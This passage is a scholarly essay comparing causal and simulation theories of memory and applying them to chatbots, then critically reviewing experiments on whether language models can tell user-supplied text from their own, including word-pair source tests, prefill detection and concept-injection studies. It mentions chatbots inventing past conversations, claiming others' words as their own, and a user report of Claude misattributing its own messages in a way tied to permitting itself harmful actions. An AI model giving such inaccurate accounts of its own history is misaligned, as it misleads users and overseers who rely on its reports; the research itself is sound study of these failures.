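The simulation theory starts from the idea that people recall the past and imagine the future with the same brain system. Nobody can have stored information from an event that hasn't happened yet, so if people imagine the future reliably, they must work from other things they know. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, sees no reason in principle why they couldn't reconstruct the past the same way. On his view, remembering is imagining the past reliably. Someone might remember a childhood birthday by drawing on other birthdays, the house and the family's habits, without having kept any information from that day.

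Michaelian rejects the requirement that a memory be causally linked to the particular event it is about. His theory does involve traces, but of a "constructive" kind, according to *Is De Brigard a simulationist?*, so the view is slightly oversimplified when it is described, as it often is, as saying that remembering needs no trace.

Michaelian gives three conditions for successful remembering. The account must be *accurate*. The process that produces it must be *reliable*, meaning that it tends to produce mostly accurate results under normal conditions, though it may go through a period of errors. The process must also be *internal*, meaning that the person contributes content, which Michaelian says may be "retained or generated", instead of repeating a diary.

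The causal and simulation theories disagree about how much the distinction between retrieved and generated content matters. On the causal theory, content with no record can't be a memory, though content with a record may still be relearned rather than remembered. On the simulation theory, a person can remember using generated content alone, so a perfect source signal could mark a genuine memory as generated. The distinction would still matter in practice under the simulation theory, because keeping information is usually the easiest way to be reliable about the past.

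One case makes the theory hard to accept. Suppose a user writing in English asks a chatbot what language they used last week. The chatbot has no record and answers "English", which is right for 98 of every 100 such users. The process is reliable, but the chatbot would give the other two users the same answer, so the answer doesn't depend on which language the user actually used. Most people would call this a good guess. Michaelian could reply that a one-word answer doesn't simulate an event, and that a chatbot reconstructing whole conversations this way would soon go wrong. That is fair for now, but as models get better at predicting what their users say, more of their guesses would count as memories under the theory.

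Bernecker objects that without a causal process connecting memories to past events, nothing would explain why the two match so well. The language example suggests that this claim is too strong. People rarely change the language they write in, and that habit explains both what the user did last week and why the guess is right.

Another of Bernecker's cases is more convincing. Jane is severely depressed, and her memory turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one. One day she meets Jennifer, who does dislike her. Jane's later memory is accurate, and the meeting helped to cause it, but she would have remembered Jennifer as unfriendly even if Jennifer had been friendly. Bernecker concludes that Jane doesn't remember the dislike. He thinks a genuine memory must depend on the past experience, so that a different experience would have produced a correspondingly different memory.

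This condition is difficult to check in people, because nobody can rerun Jane's meeting with a friendlier Jennifer. Bernecker suggests that researchers can test such dependence indirectly, by manipulating one thing and seeing whether another changes. With a chatbot they can test it directly, by altering the record and asking again. Deleting the note is a worse test, because the chatbot might then guess "nuts" even if its original answer came from the note.

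### Confabulation and misremembering

The two theories also disagree about what goes wrong when people confabulate. Sarah Robins, a causal theorist, starts from lists of related words that lead people to recall "sleep" when it wasn't on the list. In the abstract of *Misremembering* (2016), she argues that this is a distinct kind of error that depends on retaining something of the event. People couldn't make this mistake without remembering the theme of the list. She calls it *misremembering* and contrasts it with confabulation, which is wholly inaccurate.

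A chatbot could misremember too. Suppose a user has written that their sister can't eat almonds, walnuts, cashews or pecans, and the chatbot later adds hazelnuts to the list. This error still depends on the record, because if the list had been prawns, crab and mussels, the chatbot might have added lobster instead. An invented conversation has no such connection to anything the user said.

Michaelian describes Robins's scheme, which is based on whether a person retained information from the event and whether their account is accurate. Michaelian then replaces retention with reliability.

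| | Accurate account | Inaccurate account |
|---|---|---|
| Robins: information retained | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Robins: no information retained | Relearning | Confabulation |
| Michaelian: reliable process | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Michaelian: unreliable process | True confabulation | False confabulation |

Michaelian objects that Robins's classification has no place for a confabulation that happens to be true, like Roger's story about the magic show. Such a story is accurate without retention, so it falls into the same category as relearning. Michaelian avoids this by treating relearning as a failure of internality. Both he and Bernecker count an invented account as a confabulation even if it is true, although most definitions require the account to be false.

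Bernecker keeps the causal approach but drops the requirement of falsity. For him, people confabulate when they seem to remember something but the apparent memory doesn't depend on a corresponding past experience, either because there was no such experience or because any match is luck. He separates relearning from confabulation in another way, by noting that someone who relearns acquires the information again and usually doesn't mistake this for remembering. If they do, Bernecker counts the mistake as a source-monitoring error and sees nothing wrong with the relearning itself.

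Michaelian, by contrast, holds that people confabulate when the process that constructs their memories is unreliable. He cites a patient, SD, who had suffered a severe head injury. When asked what he had done the day before, SD said that he had won a race and received a piece of meat, which someone put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race, so he was combining pieces of real events in a way unlikely to produce the truth.

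This gives monitoring a limited role. Michaelian contrasts SD with people in "lost in the mall" experiments, who imagine in detail a childhood event that never happened and later take it for a memory. Their imagination worked normally, since they weren't trying to describe a real event, but they later misjudged the source of what they had imagined. SD was trying to describe the day before, and the process that should have done this failed. Poor monitoring may have kept him from rejecting his story, but it didn't produce it. Other researchers, such as the philosopher William Hirstein, think that confabulation always involves failed monitoring. Michaelian leaves this open and suggests that a full account of successful remembering would presumably add a fourth condition, adequate metacognition.

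Each side has counterexamples to the other's definition. Michaelian imagines a confabulating patient whose story about yesterday contains one retained detail, such as the dress his wife was wearing. A memory trace contributed to the story, but the patient isn't remembering the day. Causal theorists can reply by applying their condition to each detail separately. On Bernecker's view, what someone remembers must be the same as the original content or follow from it. The patient could then remember the dress while confabulating the rest, as a chatbot might get the sister from a record but make up her allergy.

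Bernecker's attack on reliability is less successful. Jill's misleading evidence undermines her justification, but it doesn't make her memory process unreliable, so her case is a weak objection to Michaelian's account. Bernecker also mentions *boundary extension*, in which people remember seeing slightly more of a scene than was in the picture. These additions are usually accurate, and he treats them as confabulations produced by a reliable process. But earlier in the same paper, he lists boundary extension among the truth-preserving processes that can produce authentic memories. In the abstract of *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining* (2020), Michaelian maintains that his account survives Bernecker's attack, though he concedes part of Bernecker's defence of the causal account.

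### Verdicts on four model outputs

The chatbot planning a dinner might report the sister's allergy correctly, either from a record or by luck with no record. It might also present a recipe that the user supplied last week as its own new idea, or describe a conversation that never happened, as Claudius did. The table assumes that the model and its records form a single system, so a record can serve as a trace.

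| Output | Causal theory | Simulation theory | Monitoring view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report from a record | Remembering, because the content comes from Tuesday's conversation through the record | Remembering, if the process is reliable | Remembering only if a source signal correctly marks the content as retrieved |
| Accurate report with no record | Not remembering, because the match is luck | Remembering if the process is reliable, otherwise a true confabulation | Not remembering, because a correct signal would mark the content as generated |
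| Record passed off as a fresh idea | Remembering, for the same reason as the painter | Probably not remembering, because the system is trying to invent something | Not remembering, because the model doesn't treat the content as coming from the past |
| Invented conversation | Confabulation, because there was no conversation for the report to depend on | Confabulation, if the process is unreliable | Not remembering, because any signal marking the content as retrieved would be wrong |

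The causal theory classifies the recipe differently from the other two theories, though the simulation theory's classification is uncertain because Michaelian doesn't discuss this case. In *Mental Time Travel*, he writes that a person is remembering as long as the "target" of their simulation is an actual past event. A chatbot composing a new recipe seems to have no such target, and neither does the painter. To count them as remembering, a simulation theorist would have to argue that a system can aim at the past even when the person treats the result as new, or the chatbot's reply presents it as new.

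Several of the simulation theory's classifications also depend on what counts as one process. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about past conversations. It has records for 90 and answers all of those correctly. It makes up answers to the other ten and gets two right. Treated as a single process, this is 92 per cent accurate, so the eight wrong answers look like misremembering and the two lucky ones like remembering. If answering without a record is a separate process, that process is only 20 per cent accurate, and all ten answers are confabulations. The second division seems better because it predicts which answers will be wrong. But it sorts answers by whether there is a record behind them, which reintroduces the distinction between retrieved and generated content as a guide to reliability.

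If we treat the record as external, like a diary, the verdicts on the accurate report change, and it would count as relearning rather than remembering under both the causal theory and the simulation theory. The monitoring view can't distinguish the two if its source signal only separates retrieved from generated content, since relearned content is also retrieved. The student with the burnt palm knows exactly where his formulae come from but still doesn't remember the book. If he is a fair comparison, a correct source signal isn't enough for remembering, even when the content is true and comes from the past.

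### Remembering as the subject has it

Defenders of the monitoring view can reply that the causal theory answers a different question. Michaelian and Robins describe it as a third-person account, which replaced attempts to explain remembering from the rememberer's own point of view. The painter's parents can see that his picture comes from the farm, but for him it is only imagination. He can't tell anyone what the farm was like, and if his parents described it wrongly, he would have no reason to correct them. A theory that groups him with someone fondly recalling the farm leaves out what remembering is like for the rememberer.

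Mahr makes this reply more precise. He holds that an episodic memory represents its own causal history as well as the event, while the painter represents only the event. Even Michaelian acknowledges that, on many accounts, successful episodic memory also lets people know how they know what happened.

The reply shows that the painter lacks something important, but not that he isn't remembering. He could remember without being aware of it, much as a person can be angry without realising it. The monitoring view also depends on causal history, because a representation that some content comes from one's own experience is correct only if the content does come from there. When a chatbot's signal marks an invented conversation as retrieved, the signal is wrong because the conversation never happened.

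The reply is also harder to apply to a language model than to a person, because it appeals to what remembering is like for the subject, and nobody has shown that remembering is like anything for a model. Defenders could appeal instead to what the verdict allows a system to do, such as stand by a true report or withdraw an invented one. A source signal might well give a chatbot that ability. But then the reply is no longer about experience, and the painter's case suggests that a system can remember without this ability.

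## Can models tell what they were given from what they produced?

In July 2026, Ranjan and colleagues published a behavioural test of whether models have something close to a source signal. They gave six open-weight models a reality-monitoring task that psychologists use on people. The task measures whether a model can tell who supplied a word. A chatbot that suggested a nut allergy needs this ability to avoid later attributing the suggestion to the user. The task doesn't involve invented conversations. Every word in it is already in the conversation when the question comes, so all of it counts as retrieved in the sense used here.

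### The word-pair task

The model receives a first word, such as "bed", with either a second word or a blank. If there is a second word (a *given word*), the model copies it. If there is a blank, the model makes up a single English word that it hasn't used before (an *own word*). It also rates how closely the two words are related, from 0 to 100. It then labels the second word "external" (provided in the task) or "internal" (imagined by the model) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

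The model writes the second word in both cases. A word it was given appears in both the user's message and the model's reply, while a word it came up with itself appears only in the reply. To answer correctly from the transcript, the model has to check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank.

Ranjan and colleagues arranged the conversation in three ways:

- *Single-Turn.* The model completes the pair, rates it, names the source and gives its confidence in one reply. Each pair gets a fresh context window.
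- *Trial-Chain.* The model does the same four things in four successive turns, with the earlier turns still in view.
- *Episodic-Chain.* The model completes and rates a whole list of pairs before any question about sources. Each question then shows only the first word of a pair and asks where its partner came from.

The delayed test used set sizes of 20 and 40. At 20, the model completed ten pairs and answered ten questions, and at 40 it did twenty of each. Both sizes had equal numbers of given words and words the model had produced. In half of the runs, each new message began with feedback on the model's previous response. Every model did 200 runs for each combination of set size and feedback.

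Four of the six models were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights. Each size came in an ordinary version and one trained to tolerate compression (QAT). The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token.

### Testing straight away

In the Single-Turn and Trial-Chain arrangements, all six models identified their own words 100 per cent of the time. Their accuracy on the words they were given varied. Llama 3.3 identified 94 per cent of them in Single-Turn and all of them in Trial-Chain, but Gemma 12B identified only 48 per cent in Trial-Chain.

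Some of these errors began before the model was asked about sources, when it miscopied the given word. Ranjan and colleagues call these miscopies reading hallucinations. Gemma 12B miscopied 63 per cent of given words in Single-Turn and 10 per cent in Trial-Chain.

It is debatable whether the source judgement after such a slip is wrong. Suppose the prompt contains "bed, tired", and the model writes "bed, pillow" and then calls the second word internal. The scoring counts this as an error because the prompt contained a second word, but the model did make up "pillow". The percentages for Gemma 12B in Trial-Chain imply that it miscopied 15 words and called all of them internal.

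But that doesn't account for most of its errors, because it copied the other 129 given words correctly and still called 60 of them its own. In Single-Turn, it had recognized all 53 of the correctly copied words as given. It never called one of its own words a given one in Trial-Chain, so it wasn't simply guessing there. It seems to have had some ability to tell the sources apart, but also a strong tendency to claim words as its own. Most of the other models showed the same tendency in this experiment, except where they made almost no errors.

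### Testing after a delay

The delayed test reversed the result. Without feedback, the six models identified 76 per cent of the words they were given but only 38 per cent of those they had produced.

Ranjan and colleagues say that the model's own word was still in the active context window during the immediate test, and that the delay removed this shortcut. But they also say that the model's replies accumulated in the same window and carried over into the test. The words were further back, behind other pairs, but a model that found the right pair could still read the answer. This makes the test a poor imitation of a delayed test for people, who no longer have the list and must rely on memory.

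Even this is uncertain, because the earliest pairs might have been outside the model's context by the time of the test. The researchers ran the models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and left the context length at its default. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory, while a copy of Ollama's *FAQ* lists 2,048. At a rough estimate, a run at set size 40 with feedback takes more than 5,000 tokens, which would exceed the smaller defaults. The researchers used a high-performance cluster, though, so they may well have had one of the larger ones.

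### A habit of answering "external"

According to Ranjan and colleagues, the source-monitoring framework predicts the advantage for given words, because given words should leave more perceptual and contextual detail to go by after a delay.

The trouble is that a habit of answering "external" produces the same pattern. Imagine a model that can't tell the sources apart at all and says "external" to three words in four, at random. It will get 75 per cent of given words right and 25 per cent of its own. Now put five such models in a group with one that discriminates well and has no bias:

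| | Given words correct | Own words correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models that say "external" 75% of the time | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| One model that discriminates well | 82% | 82% | 1.8 |
| Average of these six imaginary models | 76% | 35% | |
| Average of the six real models | 76% | 38% | |

The imaginary group's averages are very close to the real ones, although five of its members cannot distinguish who supplied what. The real group may have been similar, since most of the models had a d' of about zero without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d' of 2.01 at set size 20 and 1.62 at set size 40.

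Gemma 27B-QAT shows the pattern most clearly. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it got all of its own words wrong, and in the other 24 it got them all right. A model that checked each word separately would be very likely to produce some runs with both right and wrong answers.

Reading the gap as an advantage for given words also has a more basic problem. In a test with two answers, telling given words from the model's own words is a single ability. If the assumptions behind d' hold, any difference between the two accuracy scores is response bias. The difference is highly statistically significant across 72,000 answers, but response bias alone would also produce a significant difference.

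The framework can also explain a bias, through the "it had to be you" effect, which depends on people looking for traces of their own effort and failing to find them. But the models may have leaned towards "external" because they misread the question. Each question in the delayed test showed only the first word of a pair, labelled as the test word, and the first word always came from the user. A model that took the question to be about that word would answer "external" every time, which is correct for that word. In the immediate test, the question was clearly about the second word, which might be why the models didn't lean the same way there. Showing the second word in the delayed test would be an easy way to check this.

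Llama 3.3 evidently understood the question, and its scores are better than they look because a short test limits how high d' can go. With the usual correction for perfect scores, the maximum is about 2.8 for five words of each kind and about 3.4 for ten. Llama 3.3 came fairly close to the maximum at set size 20 but reached only about half of it at set size 40. It could usually tell its own words from the user's, but it was clearly worse with the longer list.

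Llama 4 is the largest of the six models but did no better than some of the smaller ones. Ranjan and colleagues also suggest, based on this result, that performance depends on how much of the network is active at once. They acknowledge that the idea needs testing, and one model is too few to show it, particularly since the six also differ in family and training.

### What feedback changed

The feedback told the model whether its last response was right and, during the test, which source was correct. With this feedback, average accuracy was 57 per cent for both given words and the model's own words, so the gap disappeared.

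The averages don't support the researchers' interpretation that feedback improved the models' judgement of their own words beyond shifting a response bias. With the two kinds of word weighted equally, overall accuracy was 57.4 per cent without feedback and 56.6 per cent with it. On average, the models stopped favouring "external" but became no better at telling the sources apart.

The average conceals changes in opposite directions. At set size 20, feedback raised Llama 3.3's d' from 2.01 to 2.28, while Gemma 12B's fell to −0.95, the score of an unbiased model that gets about a third of its answers right. To be wrong this consistently, a model has to pick up something that varies with the source and treat it as evidence for the wrong one.

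Short lists may have contributed to this. If a list contains five given words and five own words in random order, after a question about an own word only four of the other nine words are own words. A model that repeated the answer named in the latest feedback would be right 44 per cent of the time, for a d' of about −0.3. That is well short of −0.95, so list length can't be the whole explanation. Ranjan and colleagues think Gemma 12B may have overreacted to being corrected, an effect that other researchers have found in language models' confidence.

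Feedback also raised the odds of a reading hallucination almost fourfold, and more than that at set size 40. Llama 3.3 was almost unaffected. In the immediate test, leaving out the miscopied words brought most models' accuracy on given words back to near-perfect, but this time it did not. With feedback, the models were a little less accurate about given words they had copied correctly (53 per cent) than about ones they had miscopied (59 per cent).

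People seem to benefit more from correction than models do. In a conference abstract, *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) report that feedback about accuracy helped people identify the source of things they had imagined and improved their judgements of their own performance. However, they compared feedback about accuracy with feedback about speed, while the experiment with models compared feedback with no feedback.

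### Confidence

Even a model that often mistakes the source of a statement could be useful if it were less confident when it was wrong. A chatbot could then say "I think you told me this" and ask the user to confirm.

There was some sign of this in Single-Turn. Goodman–Kruskal *gamma* measures how well confidence goes with accuracy. Among all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, excluding ties in confidence, gamma is the share in which the correct answer had the higher confidence minus the share in which it had the lower. Gemma 12B's gamma was 0.77 in Single-Turn, so its correct answers had the higher confidence in about 88 per cent of the untied pairs. In Trial-Chain, its gamma was −0.28 and the share was 36 per cent.

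In the delayed test, confidence ratings barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Within the same run, correct answers got ratings that were on average 0.001 points higher on the six-point scale. Without feedback they were 0.06 points higher, and with feedback they were 0.06 points lower. The ratings depended far more on which model was answering. Llama 4 never chose the highest rating in 12,000 answers, and Gemma 27B-QAT chose the lowest only three times.

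Ranjan and colleagues also report *Type 2 AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Llama 3.3 was most accurate at set size 20 with feedback, but its Type 2 AUC there was only 0.34, so choosing which answers to trust by their confidence would have been worse than choosing at random.

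The researchers note that Llama 3.3's low Type 2 AUC reflects a difference in confidence between given and own words. It doesn't mean that the model was more confident in its wrong answers within each kind of word. Suppose a model gives every given word a confidence of 5 and every own word a 4, and gets all 100 own words right and 10 of 100 given words wrong. All the errors have a confidence of 5, while more than half of the correct answers have a 4, so the Type 2 AUC is 0.24. Yet within each kind of word, confidence is constant and therefore unrelated to accuracy. For given words alone, feedback strengthened the link between Llama 3.3's confidence and its accuracy. Its Type 2 AUC also leaves out runs in which it made no mistakes, since there were no errors to compare with the correct answers.

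The overall figure still matters to someone using the model, because they don't know in advance which kind of word they have. A developer who knew could correct for the difference, but wouldn't need to ask the model.

### How people do on word pairs

The models' words came from lists that psychologists use to produce false memories. An earlier study used the same materials with people, but Ranjan and colleagues withhold its reference for anonymous review and give none of its scores. They report only that people tended to mistake imagined words for given ones, and that people's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy for given words than for imagined ones, where they were equally certain whether they were right or wrong. Dijkstra and colleagues found something similar in perception, where people's confidence didn't track their mistakes about imagined gratings.

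In the experiment by Garrison and colleagues with pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", participants studied eight lists of 24 pairs and took a test right after each list, which included 12 new words. They identified sources better when they had spoken the pairs aloud than when they had only thought them. They were worse at identifying their own words when they heard the pairs through headphones than when they read them on a screen, presumably because words people say in their heads resemble words they have heard. The models had no such difference in format to use, since the words they were given and the words they produced were both text.

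The tendency to externalise was about equally strong in all these conditions, but it was measured in a way that isn't comparable with the models' scores. People could also answer "new", and Garrison and colleagues calculated the share of errors on each kind of word that were mistakes about its source. Suppose people mistake the source of 10 words in 100 of each kind, and wrongly call 8 of their own words and 15 of the given words new. Source mistakes then make up 56 per cent of the errors on their own words and 40 per cent of those on given words, even though people confused the sources equally often. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from the participants' better recognition of their own words. Other experiments have found an externalising bias by other measures, such as people crediting entirely new words to an outside source.

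Cooper, Plaisted-Grant and colleagues (2016), in *Reality Monitoring and Metamemory in Adults with Autism Spectrum Conditions*, used a task closer to what the models did. Participants read some complete word pairs aloud, and completed others before saying them aloud. The experimenter did the same with the remaining pairs. Participants were then asked either who had spoken a pair or whether its second word had been seen or imagined. These questions are separate because a person can speak a word that someone else supplied. The 24 autistic adults were less accurate than the 24 comparison adults on both questions, but their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy only on whether the word had been seen or imagined. A model's confidence might therefore be useless for one kind of source judgement but more informative for another, and the word-pair test covers only one kind.

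People in these studies were well above chance, unlike most of the models in the delayed test. The models resembled people mainly in the direction of their errors. They also had a cue of the kind that people use. They rated the pairs they had completed themselves as more closely related than the given pairs, by about 13 points out of 100, so a closely related partner was more likely to be their own. Most of the models had a d' near zero, so they evidently made little use of this cue.

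### Beyond word lists

The results may not apply to current chatbots. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024 and Gemma 3 and Llama 4 from the spring of 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. The large number of runs doesn't make the results more likely to apply to other models. The models always chose the most probable next token, so runs with the same model differed only in their words and conditions, and 200 such runs are more like testing one person 200 times than testing 200 people.

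The word lists also contain only two sources, the user and the model, in a single conversation. A working chatbot may also have search results, tool outputs and notes from earlier sessions in its context window. In a post titled *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it inofrmation*, a user of Kagi, a search company whose assistant can run Claude, reports that the model kept insisting the user was "showing" it material from its own web searches. If Kagi's software put the search results in the user's turn, the model was reading the transcript correctly, much as Dwyer suspected when Claude credited him with its own messages. We can't tell from such reports how common the problem is. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not for months, and he suspects that people notice only when the model gives itself permission to do something harmful.

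*Mine or Yours?* (2026) tested a related confusion in a controlled experiment, using Qwen and Llama models in pairs. Each model had a card stating its own assignment, and one of the two also received its partner's memory through a direct link between their internal states instead of as text. Without the link, the receiving model never claimed its partner's assignment as its own. With the link and equal weight on both memories, Qwen did so in 49.3 per cent of its answers and Llama in 49.1 per cent. With double weight on the partner's memory, the figures rose to 95.8 and 85.1 per cent.

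The partner's information reached the receiving model, which correctly reported in every answer a surcharge that appeared only on the partner's card. But each assignment belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, so a model that ignored whose it was would be wrong about half the time. At equal weight, the receiving model was wrong about that often. It may have been unable to tell the partner's information from its own because the linked memory overlaid the receiver's context, whereas a text message has a separate place after the receiver's card. However, a message also contains only a short reflection by the partner, while the link carries the partner's whole memory.

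## Do models consult an internal state or reread the text?

In the word-pair test, Llama 3.3 could usually tell its own words from the user's, but its answers don't show how it did so. A model can correctly say "I wrote that" without using any internal state left over from writing the words. The transcript may show the words in an assistant turn, or they may be in the model's usual style. The model may also work out again what it would say at that point and find that the words match. Similarly, a person who finds an old unsigned letter they wrote can recognise their own opinions and turns of phrase without remembering writing it.

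But a person may also remember writing the letter. A model could do something similar by consulting its internal state from just before it wrote. In ordinary use, this gives the same answer as rereading the text, so researchers have to interfere with the model to tell the two methods apart. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) did this with nine of the company's Claude models.

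### Recognising a style

Earlier studies, which Lindsey reviews, mostly showed models a finished text and asked who wrote it, and their results conflict. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models had some ability to tell their own text from text by people or other models, and that this ability correlated with a preference for their own text. Tim Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because the models chose whichever answer they rated best. Rudolf Laine and colleagues got mixed results, with some models scoring clearly above chance.

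More recent work suggests that these tests measure how closely a text resembles what the model would write, whether or not the model wrote it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) presented one-sentence summaries of news articles to Llama 3.1 70B, outside the conversations they came from, and asked whether it had written them. The model gave the answer "me" an average probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people and for famous passages. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the text predictor from which Meta made the assistant.

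G. then told the model to be a pirate, a dragon, a librarian or one of 19 other characters, both when writing summaries and when judging them. Each character tended to claim its own summaries, with an average probability of 0.78. In its ordinary role as an assistant, the model claimed the librarian's summaries at 0.89 but the pirate's at only 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries at 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's at 0.30. A chatbot that suggested a nut-free menu might therefore deny having done so if a developer had since changed its character.

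### Entropy on the model's own text

Models also respond differently to their own writing when nobody asks them about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with *entropy*, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. Entropy is measured in nats. If a model gives "nuts" a probability of 90 per cent and "shellfish" 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.33 nats. It would be 0.69 nats for an even split and zero if the model were certain.

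Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, about what it would have if one token had a 99.7 per cent probability and another had the rest. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, similar to a choice between five or six equally likely tokens. The contrast exaggerates the effect of authorship, because chat replies differ from web pages in many ways besides who wrote them.

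For a fairer comparison, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee. They then measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers, placed in its own turn of the conversation. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Overall, they report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text. In the comparisons that come closest to isolating authorship, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion weights and roughly zero for models with about 2 billion.

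A model could show this gap without keeping any trace of having written the text. The *surprise* of a token is −ln p, so in the example above "nuts" has a surprise of 0.11 nats and "shellfish" 2.30. If the model samples the word from its own probabilities, its average surprise is 0.33, the same as the entropy. If another writer picks each word half the time, the model's average surprise is 1.20. A running tally of surprise would therefore tend to separate the model's own text from other people's.

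G. and Lindsey found internal states that vary with surprise. When they artificially pushed the model towards the high-surprise states, its entropy rose. They also measured how entropy changes after a single token, and found that this relation fits approximately:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here *H* is the entropy before the token, *H′* is the entropy after it, *S* is the token's surprise, and *a* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. If a token is exactly as surprising as the model expected, *S* equals *H* and only *β* is left. On web text, *β* was close to zero, so such tokens barely changed the entropy. In chats, *β* was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after such a token. But the chat measurements all came from the start of a reply, and *β* may differ later in the reply.

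Low surprise can't be the whole basis for a model's claims of authorship. Llama 3.1 70B also has very low entropy on texts it has memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet in G.'s test it correctly denied having written them.

The difference in entropy between a model's own text and other text seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same entropy on the assistant's answers as on other models' answers. In OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the gap first appeared after training on example replies, and only in the assistant's turn. It spread to text in other positions after training on preferences between replies. G. and Lindsey were surprised that these methods produced the gap, because neither trains a model on replies it generates during training.

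### Four criteria for introspection

Lower entropy shows that a model responds to its own text, but a report about an internal state requires more. Lindsey says that a model demonstrates introspective awareness if its description of such a state meets four criteria:

1. *Accuracy.* The description is true.
2. *Grounding.* The description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so fails this criterion, although the statement is true.
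3. *Internality.* The influence of the state on the description stays inside the network. A model that notices its own strange replies and concludes that something is wrong with it fails, because the evidence is in its output.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model internally registers the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, so that the report isn't the first place where the fact appears.

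The fourth criterion requires a higher-order representation, and Lindsey uses a thought experiment to explain why the other three aren't enough. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. Its answer is accurate and depends on an internal state, but the model had not represented anything about that state before it said the word.

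Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments don't directly demonstrate metacognitive representations. They provide indirect evidence because he asks the model questions, such as whether it notices an unexpected thought, that it couldn't answer just by having an impulse to say a word.

### A word the model didn't choose

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. To find the pattern of activations for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations when the model received the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He could then add this pattern to the activations while the model processed something else, a method he calls *concept injection*.

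In the experiment closest to source monitoring, the researcher showed a model a sentence unrelated to bread and asked for the word that came to mind. Before the model could answer, he inserted "bread" in its turn as if the model had said it. He then asked whether it had meant to say "bread" or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey next ran the same conversation while injecting the bread pattern into the activations before the answer. The models were less likely to disown the word, with the largest change in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it invented a reason for having thought of it. In one case it then backed away from its explanation, apparently finding it too odd. The text was the same with and without the injection, so neither the style of the word nor the turn markers can explain the difference.

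Injecting the pattern after the answer, while the model was reading the question about whether the answer was an accident, had no similar effect. So the bread pattern had to be in the model's activations before the word, not just when the model gave its verdict. Lindsey also compared the results with injections of unrelated concepts, and checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

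A model computes a prediction before each token of its reply. The researcher's word doesn't erase that prediction, so the model has something to check the word against. It doesn't need an unbroken memory for this check. If software feeds the whole transcript in again, the model recomputes essentially the same activations at each position, because they depend only on the text up to that point. Rereading the text can therefore put the model back in the state it was in just before the answer, which doesn't happen to a person reading an old letter.

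This makes the distinction between consulting a state and rereading the text less sharp for a model than for a person. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from working out the answer again from the words alone to retrieving the earlier prediction. His experiment rules out a check that uses only the words. But when the sentence's tokens carry a bread pattern, a model that guessed again which word the sentence would bring to mind might also guess "bread". The results are therefore consistent with the model consulting a stored intention, but they don't quite prove that it did.

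### Swapping the stored question

G. and Lindsey tested explicit reports differently. They told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer a question and then say whether they had done so. The questions came in pairs, one open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and one specific ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). When the researchers started the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", the model tended to report correctly that they had written the beginning.

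They then replaced the stored activations for the open question with those for the haggis question and left the answer unchanged. They did this for the five topics in which short prefills reliably led to detection. The swap reduced the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

The opposite swap made the model report that answers it had chosen freely had been prefilled. This could happen, for example, when it had written about pizza and the researchers swapped in the activations for the haggis question. They produced this error for all eight topics they tried, but they counted a topic as a success if the swap worked at any of several points in the reply. Swapping at the first token worked for five topics.

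Both kinds of swap could change the verdict even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before the assessment began. The model evidently compares the answer with its stored activations when it needs a verdict, rather than relying on a mismatch detected while writing. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the model's internal patterns for surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. So the model's explicit reports don't depend on the states that help lower its entropy on its own text. A model might become less certain when it reads someone else's words in its turn and still report them as its own when asked.

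G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as the model's intention to write about a certain topic, but the activations for "Describe haggis" also carry the request itself. After the swap, an answer about pizza doesn't match the request, so a reader who knew nothing of the model's plans would find it suspicious too. Lindsey's bread experiment is better in this respect because the request stays the same. Together, the two experiments give good evidence that models compare an answer with activations that preceded it, and weaker evidence that those activations represent an intention.

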